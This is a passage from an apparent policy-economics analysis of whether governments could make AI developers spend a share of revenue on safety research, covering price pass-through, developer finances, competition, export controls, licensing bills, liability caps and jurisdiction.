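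Some safety research is still commercially valuable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product, so the inventor has a reason to keep the method secret. Other findings are dangerous to publish, such as a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping criminals. Paying universities to do the research, as Romer's boards might, would avoid some of these difficulties. But outside researchers often need access to the most advanced models, and developers have commercial and security reasons to restrict that access.

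Romer's vote is poorly suited to safety research, even if developers can share the results, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. Suppose $1 million of research prevents $5 million of harm, only $500,000 of which would have fallen on developers. They would vote against paying for the research, even though it prevents harm worth five times its cost. A legislature that wanted this research would have to impose the minimum itself, as Brazil's did for electricity generators.

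## Could AI developers pass the cost on, or absorb it?

Electricity customers in Brazil pay for the research minimum there, but no regulator sets the price of an AI model, so a legislature that imposed a minimum on AI developers could not assume that their customers would pay for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16,956 million, so a 1% levy would have come to about $170 million. Whether customers or investors ended up paying would depend largely on which competitors owed the same levy.

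### If every developer pays

Developers charge by monthly subscription or by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If prices only just cover costs and every developer owes a fraction *t* of its revenue, the price rises from *c* to *c*/(1 − *t*). Here *c* is the cost per subscription or token, which over several years has to include training, salaries and a return for investors as well as running the models. A 1% levy would then raise prices by about 1%, and customers would bear it.

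Over a few months the result is different, because the developer has already paid for training and sets its price according to the cost of serving one more customer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of its roughly $16.3 billion in revenue. Like the unregulated monopolist, the company would set its price as if that cost had risen by 1%, or 0.15 cents, although it would owe one cent on each dollar of revenue. If it added all 0.15 cents to its prices, customers would bear about $25 million of the $170 million.

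A larger price rise would make sense under some patterns of demand. But a company that already charges its most profitable price would still see its profit fall by nearly the whole levy, unless its rivals raised their prices too.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers pass costs on. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared 18 models and found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price. Du concludes that developers pass on only part of their training costs. However, models that cost more to train also tend to be better, which would raise their price anyway. And if training makes up 43% of a model's total cost, a 1% rise in training cost raises the total by 0.43%, so a 0.43% price rise would pass on the full increase.

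Customers might not notice a 1% levy, because prices are falling quickly. Woolf (2026) lists the cuts in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. In July OpenAI lowered the price of its small Luna model by 80%, and on 22 September both it and Anthropic released cheaper models. By October, the average cost per token on one service that connects software to many models was 43% of its April level. A levy would probably make the next cut slightly smaller. Du estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, and at that rate a 1% fall takes about six days. The estimate is rough, and Du found no steady trend for the most advanced models.

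### If only domestic developers pay

A US levy would not apply to Chinese developers, several of which release open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so many companies can compete to sell access to it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026. A standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% less than on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

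If OpenAI had passed on a 1% levy in full, the gap with Kimi K3 would have grown from 29% to 30%. Customers who stayed with OpenAI despite a 29% gap would be unlikely to leave over a 30% one. A much larger duty would matter more, such as the roughly 25% of compute that AI Futures Project's proposal would eventually require. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, so 25% of compute would be equivalent to about 14.5% of revenue. If OpenAI passed on a cost of that size, its prices would rise by 17% and the gap with Kimi K3 would widen to 39%.

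Some customers do switch. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to different models, the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Traffic to those models still nearly tripled because the market was growing so fast. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the shift, since it attracts people who want to compare models, and Woolf describes it as the usual place to go for open-weight ones.

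Other customers have reasons to stay. Banks, hospitals and government offices need a supplier they can hold liable, and Taboga notes that many are wary of Chinese laws on access to data. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people used it, and concluded that closed developers keep their pricing power for important work. But the study compared models of very different quality, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if one model became more expensive without improving.

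### If one developer pays alone

If only one developer owed the levy, it would be competing with companies that sell very similar products under the same laws. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Woolf says that a programmer can often try a rival model by changing one setting. Moving a whole company is harder because its staff have to connect the new model to their tools and set up permissions again, so the developer might recover a little of the levy from its most settled customers.

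*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. If the last two groups left, OpenAI would collect about 81% of its earlier revenue from these users, and less once the cheaper plans are counted. The sample is small, and people often threaten to leave and then stay, but the answers suggest that a developer acting alone would lose money by passing a large charge on to its users.

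A 1% levy would be a manageable disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is three and a half times the levy, and revenue still grew by 47%.

### When demand exceeds computing capacity

The calculations so far assume that developers can serve more customers whenever they want. In October 2026 Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the main cloud companies, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's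 Gemini.

If a developer's chips can process only *K* tokens a month, the highest price at which it can keep them all busy satisfies

$$D(p) = K$$

where *D*(*p*) is the number of tokens customers would buy at price *p*. The levy does not appear in this equation. Suppose that the developer can sell 100 million units a month at $10 each. Under a 1% levy it keeps $9.90 per unit. If it raises the price to $10.10 to make up the difference, some customers leave and some of its chips sit idle. It therefore keeps the price at $10 and pays the levy itself, like any other owner of a fixed supply.

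Anthropic's usage limits suggest that it charges less than its customers would pay. It could therefore raise prices without leaving chips idle, but it could have done that before any levy. Its reasons for not raising them, such as wanting to keep customers until it has more capacity, would still apply.

The shortage also limits how long this reasoning holds. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. A levy makes each extra chip slightly less profitable, so developers would offer a little less for it. Some of the cost might then fall on the companies that own the chips. If those companies responded by building less capacity, AI customers would eventually pay higher prices.

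### Are AI developers too unprofitable to pay?

Most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 did not come from running the business, so the loss alone does not mean the company has no room for a new charge. The table combines figures from Rijo and the research firm Sacra.

| Anthropic, $ million, 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
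| Revenue | 16,286 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
| Operating loss | 693 | 567 | 1,260 |
| Accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments | 72,388 | 21,936 | 94,324 |
| Net loss | 80,748 | 23,291 | 104,039 |

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares it owes the lenders, and it records the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. The loss was very large because investors had become more optimistic about the company. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

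The operating result is a better guide to what the company can afford. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Nolan gives an adjusted profit margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion, which also excludes share-based pay. That figure overstates profit, because paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders.

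If Anthropic had paid the whole $170 million levy itself, its third-quarter operating loss would have grown by about 30%, to $737 million. The percentage is high mainly because the loss was small. The levy is about 7% of the adjusted profit and about 0.1% of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September. A company that already did enough safety research to meet the minimum would owe nothing extra.

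OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but it remains far from profitable, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. A 1% levy would cost OpenAI $100 million and increase its loss by less than 1%. By that measure the levy looks lighter for OpenAI than for Anthropic, although OpenAI depends much more on investors' willingness to cover its losses.

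Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising and their other businesses. Taboga notes that when Kimi K3 appeared, Alphabet's shares fell by 6.5% and Meta's by 5.2%, while shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that do little besides AI, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. This fits the idea that a large existing business protects a company from trouble in AI, but the comparison is only suggestive because other news affected markets on the same days.

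A levy set at the same percentage for every developer would therefore burden some more than others. Alphabet or Meta could absorb the cost for years and keep its prices unchanged to win customers, which would make it hard for Anthropic and OpenAI to raise theirs.

### How long would investors carry the cost?

Investors accept losses now because they expect large profits later, and they were still willing to do so in late 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A year of levies at the third-quarter rate would use up less than 1% of that. The shares rose on their first day even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

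A permanent levy would matter more to investors than one year's payments suggest, because it takes a percentage of revenue and they are counting on profit. If they expect the company eventually to keep a fraction *m* of its revenue as profit, and it can't pass on any of the levy, the company's value falls by the fraction

$$\frac{t}{m}$$

If a developer absorbed a 1% levy on revenue, it would lose 4% of its profit at an expected margin of 25%. Patience puts Anthropic's value at its listing at nearly $1.5 trillion, so a 4% fall would lose shareholders about $60 billion, less than a quarter of what they gained on the first day of trading. The 25% margin is an assumption, and the loss would be greater with a thinner margin.

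Capital may not stay this plentiful. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, already yield around 15%, which means lenders see a serious risk of not being repaid. Patience adds that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's planned capacity depends on financing that its supplier, Nscale, has not yet found.

If investors stopped covering losses, a developer would have to pay the levy out of customer revenue. The levy would shrink if revenue fell, but most of the compute bill would not. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and must pay much of this even if its customers use very little. It has some room to cut back. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side can end.

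A developer in that position would cut whatever it could cut quickly, including any safety research above the legal minimum. US electric utilities did much the same when they prepared for competition. A mandate would therefore protect safety research most when developers could least afford it, which is also when they would probably ask for an exemption.

### The cost of falling behind

Norvale, the hypothetical electricity distributor, could fund research without risk that a rival would overtake it, but an AI developer that diverts money and staff from capability research could fall behind. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company plans to have AI automate its own research and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

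A mandate set at 1% of revenue would delay a developer only slightly. Anthropic's compute cost about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, and 1% of its revenue, $170 million, would have bought 1.7% of that compute. In Gan's model of three racing developers, moving that share of compute out of capability research delays a developer by less than a week. If only US developers paid, their Chinese rivals would gain those few days.

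The real cost could still exceed $170 million while chips are scarce. Based on the first-half figures, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in sales for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers. If it took $170 million of compute away from customers and could not replace it, it might lose more than $1.1 billion in sales. In practice the loss would be much smaller, because the company would take the chips from less valuable work or rent more at short notice at a higher price. Some safety research also makes models more reliable, and the resulting increase in sales would recover part of the cost.

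### Could frontier AI be regulated as a utility?

If one company came to dominate frontier AI, a government could set its prices and let it recover research costs from customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, which means that one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. The main reason is that a model costs a great deal to train and little to run. If training costs *F* and each unit of use costs *c*, the average cost of supplying *Q* units is

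$$AC = \frac{F}{Q} + c$$

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, each unit costs $1 to supply and customers want 10 billion units. One company can cover its costs by charging $2 per unit. If two companies each train a model and split the market, they need to charge $3. Vipra and Korinek add that chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce and that the first company in a market gains a lasting advantage. They conclude that governments may need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and access.

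The market has instead become less concentrated since then. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, about the level of a market with five equal companies. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Vipra and Korinek had described OpenAI as the clear leader in 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's.

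Four companies still held 81% of the market in Du's data. Du calls this moderate concentration, using a threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market. The 2023 US merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, which would make the market still highly concentrated. But it was far from a monopoly, and the price cuts of 2026 suggest that the companies face serious competition.

Training costs have not produced a monopoly so far, partly because developers have to pay them again for each new generation of models. An electricity network lasts for decades, but a company with the best model may lose its lead within months. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. Such competition limits what the leader can charge, because many customers will accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price.

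The argument could still prove right. If AI begins to do most AI research, the company with the best model might improve it faster than anyone else and widen its lead. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A government might then face a real monopoly and have good reason to regulate its prices.

Until that happens, a tariff would do little to help developers recover a levy. A regulator's permission to charge more is useful only if customers can't switch to an alternative. US gas pipeline companies were allowed to collect a research surcharge, but they gave up collecting it from customers who could burn oil instead. AI customers can switch to open-weight models, which no national price regulator controls once people have downloaded them.

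Utility regulation might also encourage the wrong kind of spending. Norvale's investors earn a return on everything the regulator lets it build. A developer under the same rules would have a reason to build larger data centres than it needed, which it could use to train more powerful models. Vipra and Korinek argue that a monopoly would have less need to rush out unsafe products, but that any flaw in its models would spread through the whole economy, and that it might gain too much influence over its regulator. These risks are large compared with the benefit of recovering a 1% charge.

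## What hold would a government have over an AI developer?

A company can start training a frontier AI model without a concession from any government. It needs chips, electricity, staff and money, all of which come from private suppliers. To enforce a research minimum, a government would need something else that developers want and that it can withhold. In June 2026 the US government stopped a developer from selling its best models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

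### Permission to release a model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Capacity, officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

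On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

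The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Officials vetted each customer individually, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the norm. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models.

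A developer has a lot to lose from an order like this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day, more than a 1% research levy would have cost it for the whole quarter. A company in that position would do better to pay the quarter's levy than to lose all its sales for one day. The June order probably cost Anthropic much less than a full day's revenue for each day it lasted, because its older models stayed on sale and some customers could switch to them.

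When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This resembles a small compute mandate, but Anthropic gave no figure and no rival had to match it. The promise may also be hard to enforce. The letter that lifted the controls names three commitments, on detecting security risks, working on standards for releases and reporting malicious activity, but none on compute. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments, but Spencer Fane points out that the department set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

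The legal basis for the order is doubtful. US law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology, but a foreign customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

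Officials could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this makes access to the model an export. An expert can also reconstruct parts of an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but under the rules, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

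Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told members of Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global reports. The order came in a type of letter that the department has sent fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government has since lifted it, so a court may never rule on it.

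Doubtful authority was enough in an emergency because Anthropic complied at once. It would be a weak legal basis for a research duty, since a developer that expected to pay every year would have the time and motive to sue. Developers also object to how officials used the power. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both want a set process to replace case-by-case decisions, and the legal scholar Rozenshtein calls the June order a "standardless export letter". Anthropic accepts the power itself, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a statutory process for blocking unsafe models.

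Switching off a model would be an excessive penalty for a research shortfall and would hurt customers. A government could more credibly threaten to delay approval of the developer's next model until the company had made up the shortfall. Developers release new models every few months, so they would need approval far more often than an oil company needs a new concession. But the government would have no hold over a model that a developer kept for its own research, unless the law also covered internal use.

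### The approval bills before Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would give the government clear power to block dangerous models. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards.

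The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Regulators could also set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Compute is one of the main inputs, so this power might support a common limit on capability research like the one in Gan's model. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

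Congress could attach a research minimum to any of these powers. Under a licensing system like Schiff's, a developer could submit evidence of last year's safety research with its application to release a model. This would be simpler than separate fines, because the developer would have to prove compliance before it could earn anything from the new model.

Small fines would give a government little hold over an AI developer. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a new model 21 days before release, but the agency would have no veto. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that a developer that refused could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed on the market. That minimum is about 0.05% of Anthropic's daily revenue. According to Quartz, Anthropic has proposed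 penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, along with a government power to block releases. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill from July would go further and let the government shut down risky models.

For now the government relies on promises. Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies have some reason to keep these promises as long as officials could repeat the June order, but a later administration less interested in the subject could let them lapse.

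### Chips, export licences and Nvidia's revenue share

Advanced chips are probably the most valuable thing a government could withhold, since a developer cannot train a frontier model without them. But a US developer needs no export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas. The government's existing power applies to chips that go abroad. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

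A government can refuse the next shipment of chips but cannot easily take back those it has already let a company buy. Its hold therefore depends on how often developers need new ones. They need them often, because each generation does more work for the same electricity and demand for AI keeps growing. Smuggling weakens the hold. In December 2026 Congress held hearings on the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which Hashim and colleagues expect to continue for months.

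The US government has already used export licences to obtain a share of chipmakers' revenue. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for licences. The arrangement resembled a revenue-share mandate attached to a valuable permission, except that the money was not for research.

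A company in this position will accept a large share. If a chip sells for *P* and costs *c* to make, the company gains from selling it as long as the government's share *s* satisfies

$$(1-s)P > c, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 1-\frac{c}{P}$$

Suppose a chip sells for $12,000 and costs $5,000 to make. The company would accept the government taking any share of the revenue below 58% rather than lose the sale. If it had already made the chips and could not sell them elsewhere, it would accept almost any share. Nvidia was close to that position because it had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and orders it could no longer use.

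Critics raised two main legal objections. First, the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In 1998 the court ruled that the government could not charge exporters a harbour tax based on the value of their cargo, because the charge did not match the cost of the services they received. A 15% share of revenue does not match the cost of any service either. Second, the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing or considering a licence application.

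The government's best reply is that the companies agreed to pay. Their agreement made a legal challenge less likely, since Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue and both wanted the licences. But it does not fully answer the objection, because a company's agreement is hardly voluntary when officials would otherwise stop it from selling. Some members of Congress also objected on security grounds, arguing that if the chips would help China's military, a payment to the Treasury would not make them safer.

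The arrangement raised little money at first. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the US government had published no regulation requiring the payment. In December Trump announced a 25% share for a more powerful chip, the H200. In January 2026 the government turned to a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States on their way to customers abroad. An import tax is easier to defend under the Constitution, although a court might still ask whether it is an export tax in practice.

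A research levy charged for an export licence would face the same objections. Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees but not the constitutional ban on export taxes. Requiring the company to spend the money on its own safety research would look less like a tax, though putting that requirement in a statute would still be safer than having officials negotiate it with one company at a time.

### Federal land, grid connections and tax breaks

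In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order to make federal land available for AI data centres. It required the Defense and Energy departments to choose at least three sites each and lease them to developers, who would pay all construction costs. Developers also had to arrange enough new clean electricity, meet security standards and evaluate the national-security risks of models they trained there. A similar order could also require a minimum level of spending on safety research.

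President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any data centre had opened under it. His replacement order still offered federal land but dropped Biden's package of conditions. A president can remove conditions at any time if they exist only in an executive order. If a developer had already signed a lease containing them, they would have been much harder to remove, because a lease is a contract.

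Federal land is also easy to replace, because a developer can buy private land, and land is a small part of the cost of a data centre full of chips. A federal site is attractive mainly if it comes with permits and a power connection, which would let the data centre open sooner. A developer might accept a research duty to open a year earlier, but not one that cost more than the year was worth.

Electricity gives governments a stronger hold because large data centres may have to wait years for a grid connection. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest new users to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency, which shows that a state can attach conditions to a connection. But a distributor like Norvale must normally connect everyone who asks, so it could not refuse a developer over the developer's safety research unless a law allowed it to. Some developers could also avoid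 conditions on grid connections by building their own gas-fired generators.

Another of Warner's bills would deny owners of AI data centres a tax break called bonus depreciation unless the buildings met an environmental standard. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit at once instead of over several years. On $1 billion of chips, an immediate deduction at the 21% US corporate tax rate saves $210 million this year. Deducting the same amount in five equal yearly parts, starting this year, would be worth about $181 million today at an 8% interest rate. The tax break is therefore worth about $29 million, or about 3% of the cost of the chips.

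A profitable company would accept a research duty that cost less than the tax deduction saved it. A developer that makes no taxable profit gains nothing from the deduction until later, and much of the benefit may go to the cloud companies that own the data centres it uses. The government could withdraw the deduction for future purchases, but taking back deductions already claimed would be harder.

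### Government contracts

A government could refuse to buy AI models from developers that do too little safety research, and it would need no new power over the rest of the industry to do so. But frontier developers can do without the money. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, the full $200 million would be about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

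Anthropic has already put a contract at risk by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Quartz reports that the government responded by adding the company to a national security blacklist. Anthropic was still fighting the decision in court in June 2026. Its revenue that summer was higher than in the first half of the year, so the dispute had not driven away most of its customers.

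A blacklist could do more damage if it also stopped other government suppliers from using the developer's models. But in the Anthropic dispute, officials used this kind of power to press the developer to remove limits on its models, not to add safeguards. A safety research duty that depended on government contracts would be weak under an administration with little interest in safety.

### Protection from lawsuits and from state law

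AI developers would value protection from liability because a serious accident could lead to enormous damages claims. The United States has offered nuclear power companies this protection since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, which caps reactor operators' total liability and requires them to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a major accident.

The value of such a cap to an AI developer depends on how likely an accident is. If a company has a probability *q* of causing damage *L* in a given year, and the law limits what it must pay to *K*, the cap saves it on average

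$$q(L-K)$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $50 billion of damage, and the law caps the developer's liability at $10 billion. The cap is worth $400 million a year, which is 1% of the $40 billion the developer would not have to pay. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would owe about $680 million a year under a 1% levy, so it would refuse to accept the levy in return for the cap if it had no other reason to do the research. If the chance were 2%, the cap would be worth $800 million a year and the company would accept.

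The law could let a developer use the liability cap only if it had met the research minimum. This condition has the unusual advantage that no official would have to shut anything down, because a court would check compliance when someone sued. But victims or taxpayers would bear the damage above the cap, and the developer would have less reason to prevent it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that obeying federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under other laws. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

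Congress could also offer to override state AI laws. Developers would prefer one set of rules. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, a supporter of the original FRONTIER Act contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". But the state laws that have passed are fairly light, so an override may not be worth much to developers. CSIS notes that Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they use them.

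Support for overriding these laws has also been weak in Congress. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Senate draft that Stan described in September 2026 would override state laws, but none of the three main proposals in December would override stronger state laws. If Congress did make this exchange, the override would be hard to withdraw from one company that failed to do its research, because the states would need laws ready to apply to that company alone.

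### What could a developer move abroad?

A developer can easily move its headquarters on paper. Manus, a startup that sells AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but this did not entirely free it from Chinese control. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, Chinese officials began to examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports. The United States also has a tax rule against moves made mainly on paper. If an American company merges into a foreign one and its old shareholders own at least 80% of the combined company, the law can treat the combined company as American. A research mandate could use the same test.

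Staff can move too, but persuading hundreds of specialists to leave California together would be difficult. A developer that tried might lose some of its best researchers to rivals that stayed. Under the June order, foreign staff temporarily lost the right to work with their own company's models, which showed how dependent US developers are on them. If a government issued such orders often, those employees would have a reason to work elsewhere.

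The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can leave the country fastest of all. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy abroad in under half an hour. Yet the home government has a stronger legal hold over the weights than over customers' use of the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights is probably a release of technology under export rules, though in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have listed weights as a controlled item.

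Weights are of little commercial use without chips to run them. Data centres take years to build and depend on local power supplies, so they are the part of the business that most resembles Norvale's wires. But the developer may not own them. If it rents chips from a cloud company, it can send new work to a data centre in another country as soon as capacity is available there. US export rules cover Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them, so the US government, unlike most governments, would still have a say in where large foreign data centres get their chips.

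An AI developer that moved from the United States to Singapore would still want to sell to American businesses, and the US government could still make safety research a condition of selling there.

### Where a developer is based or where it sells

A government can apply a research minimum to companies based in its territory or to all companies that sell there. The table shows what a US developer and a Chinese developer would owe under each approach if the US set the minimum at 1% of revenue. The US developer earns $60 billion a year worldwide, including $36 billion from American customers. The Chinese developer earns $10 billion, including $1 billion in the United States.

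| $ million a year | Duty on US-based companies' worldwide revenue | Duty on all companies' US sales |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | 600 | 360 |
| Same developer after moving its base abroad | 0 | 360 |
| Chinese developer | 0 | 10 |
| Developer that only gives its model away | 0 | 0 |

A duty on sales is harder to avoid and applies more equally to foreign rivals. It raises less from the US developer because it excludes revenue from its foreign customers. Neither version reaches a developer that gives away its model and earns nothing from it, though a sales duty could apply to American companies that charge for access to the model. Those companies may have no safety researchers, so they would need to pay into a fund.

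The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative there. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability or order the provider to withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires no minimum spending on research, but if the same fine applied to companies that didn't pay a research levy of 1% of revenue, they would have good reason to pay, since the maximum fine would be three times the levy.

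Companies have sometimes responded to European rules by withholding products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its open-weight models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A government with a large market can usually withstand such refusals because developers lose a lot of revenue by leaving, but one with a small market has less room to make demands.

Suppose that a country accounts for a fraction *σ* of a developer's sales and demands that it spend a fraction *t* of its worldwide revenue on research. For each dollar of local sales it gives up by leaving, the developer loses *k* dollars after saving the cost of serving those customers. It will stay if

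$$t < k\sigma$$

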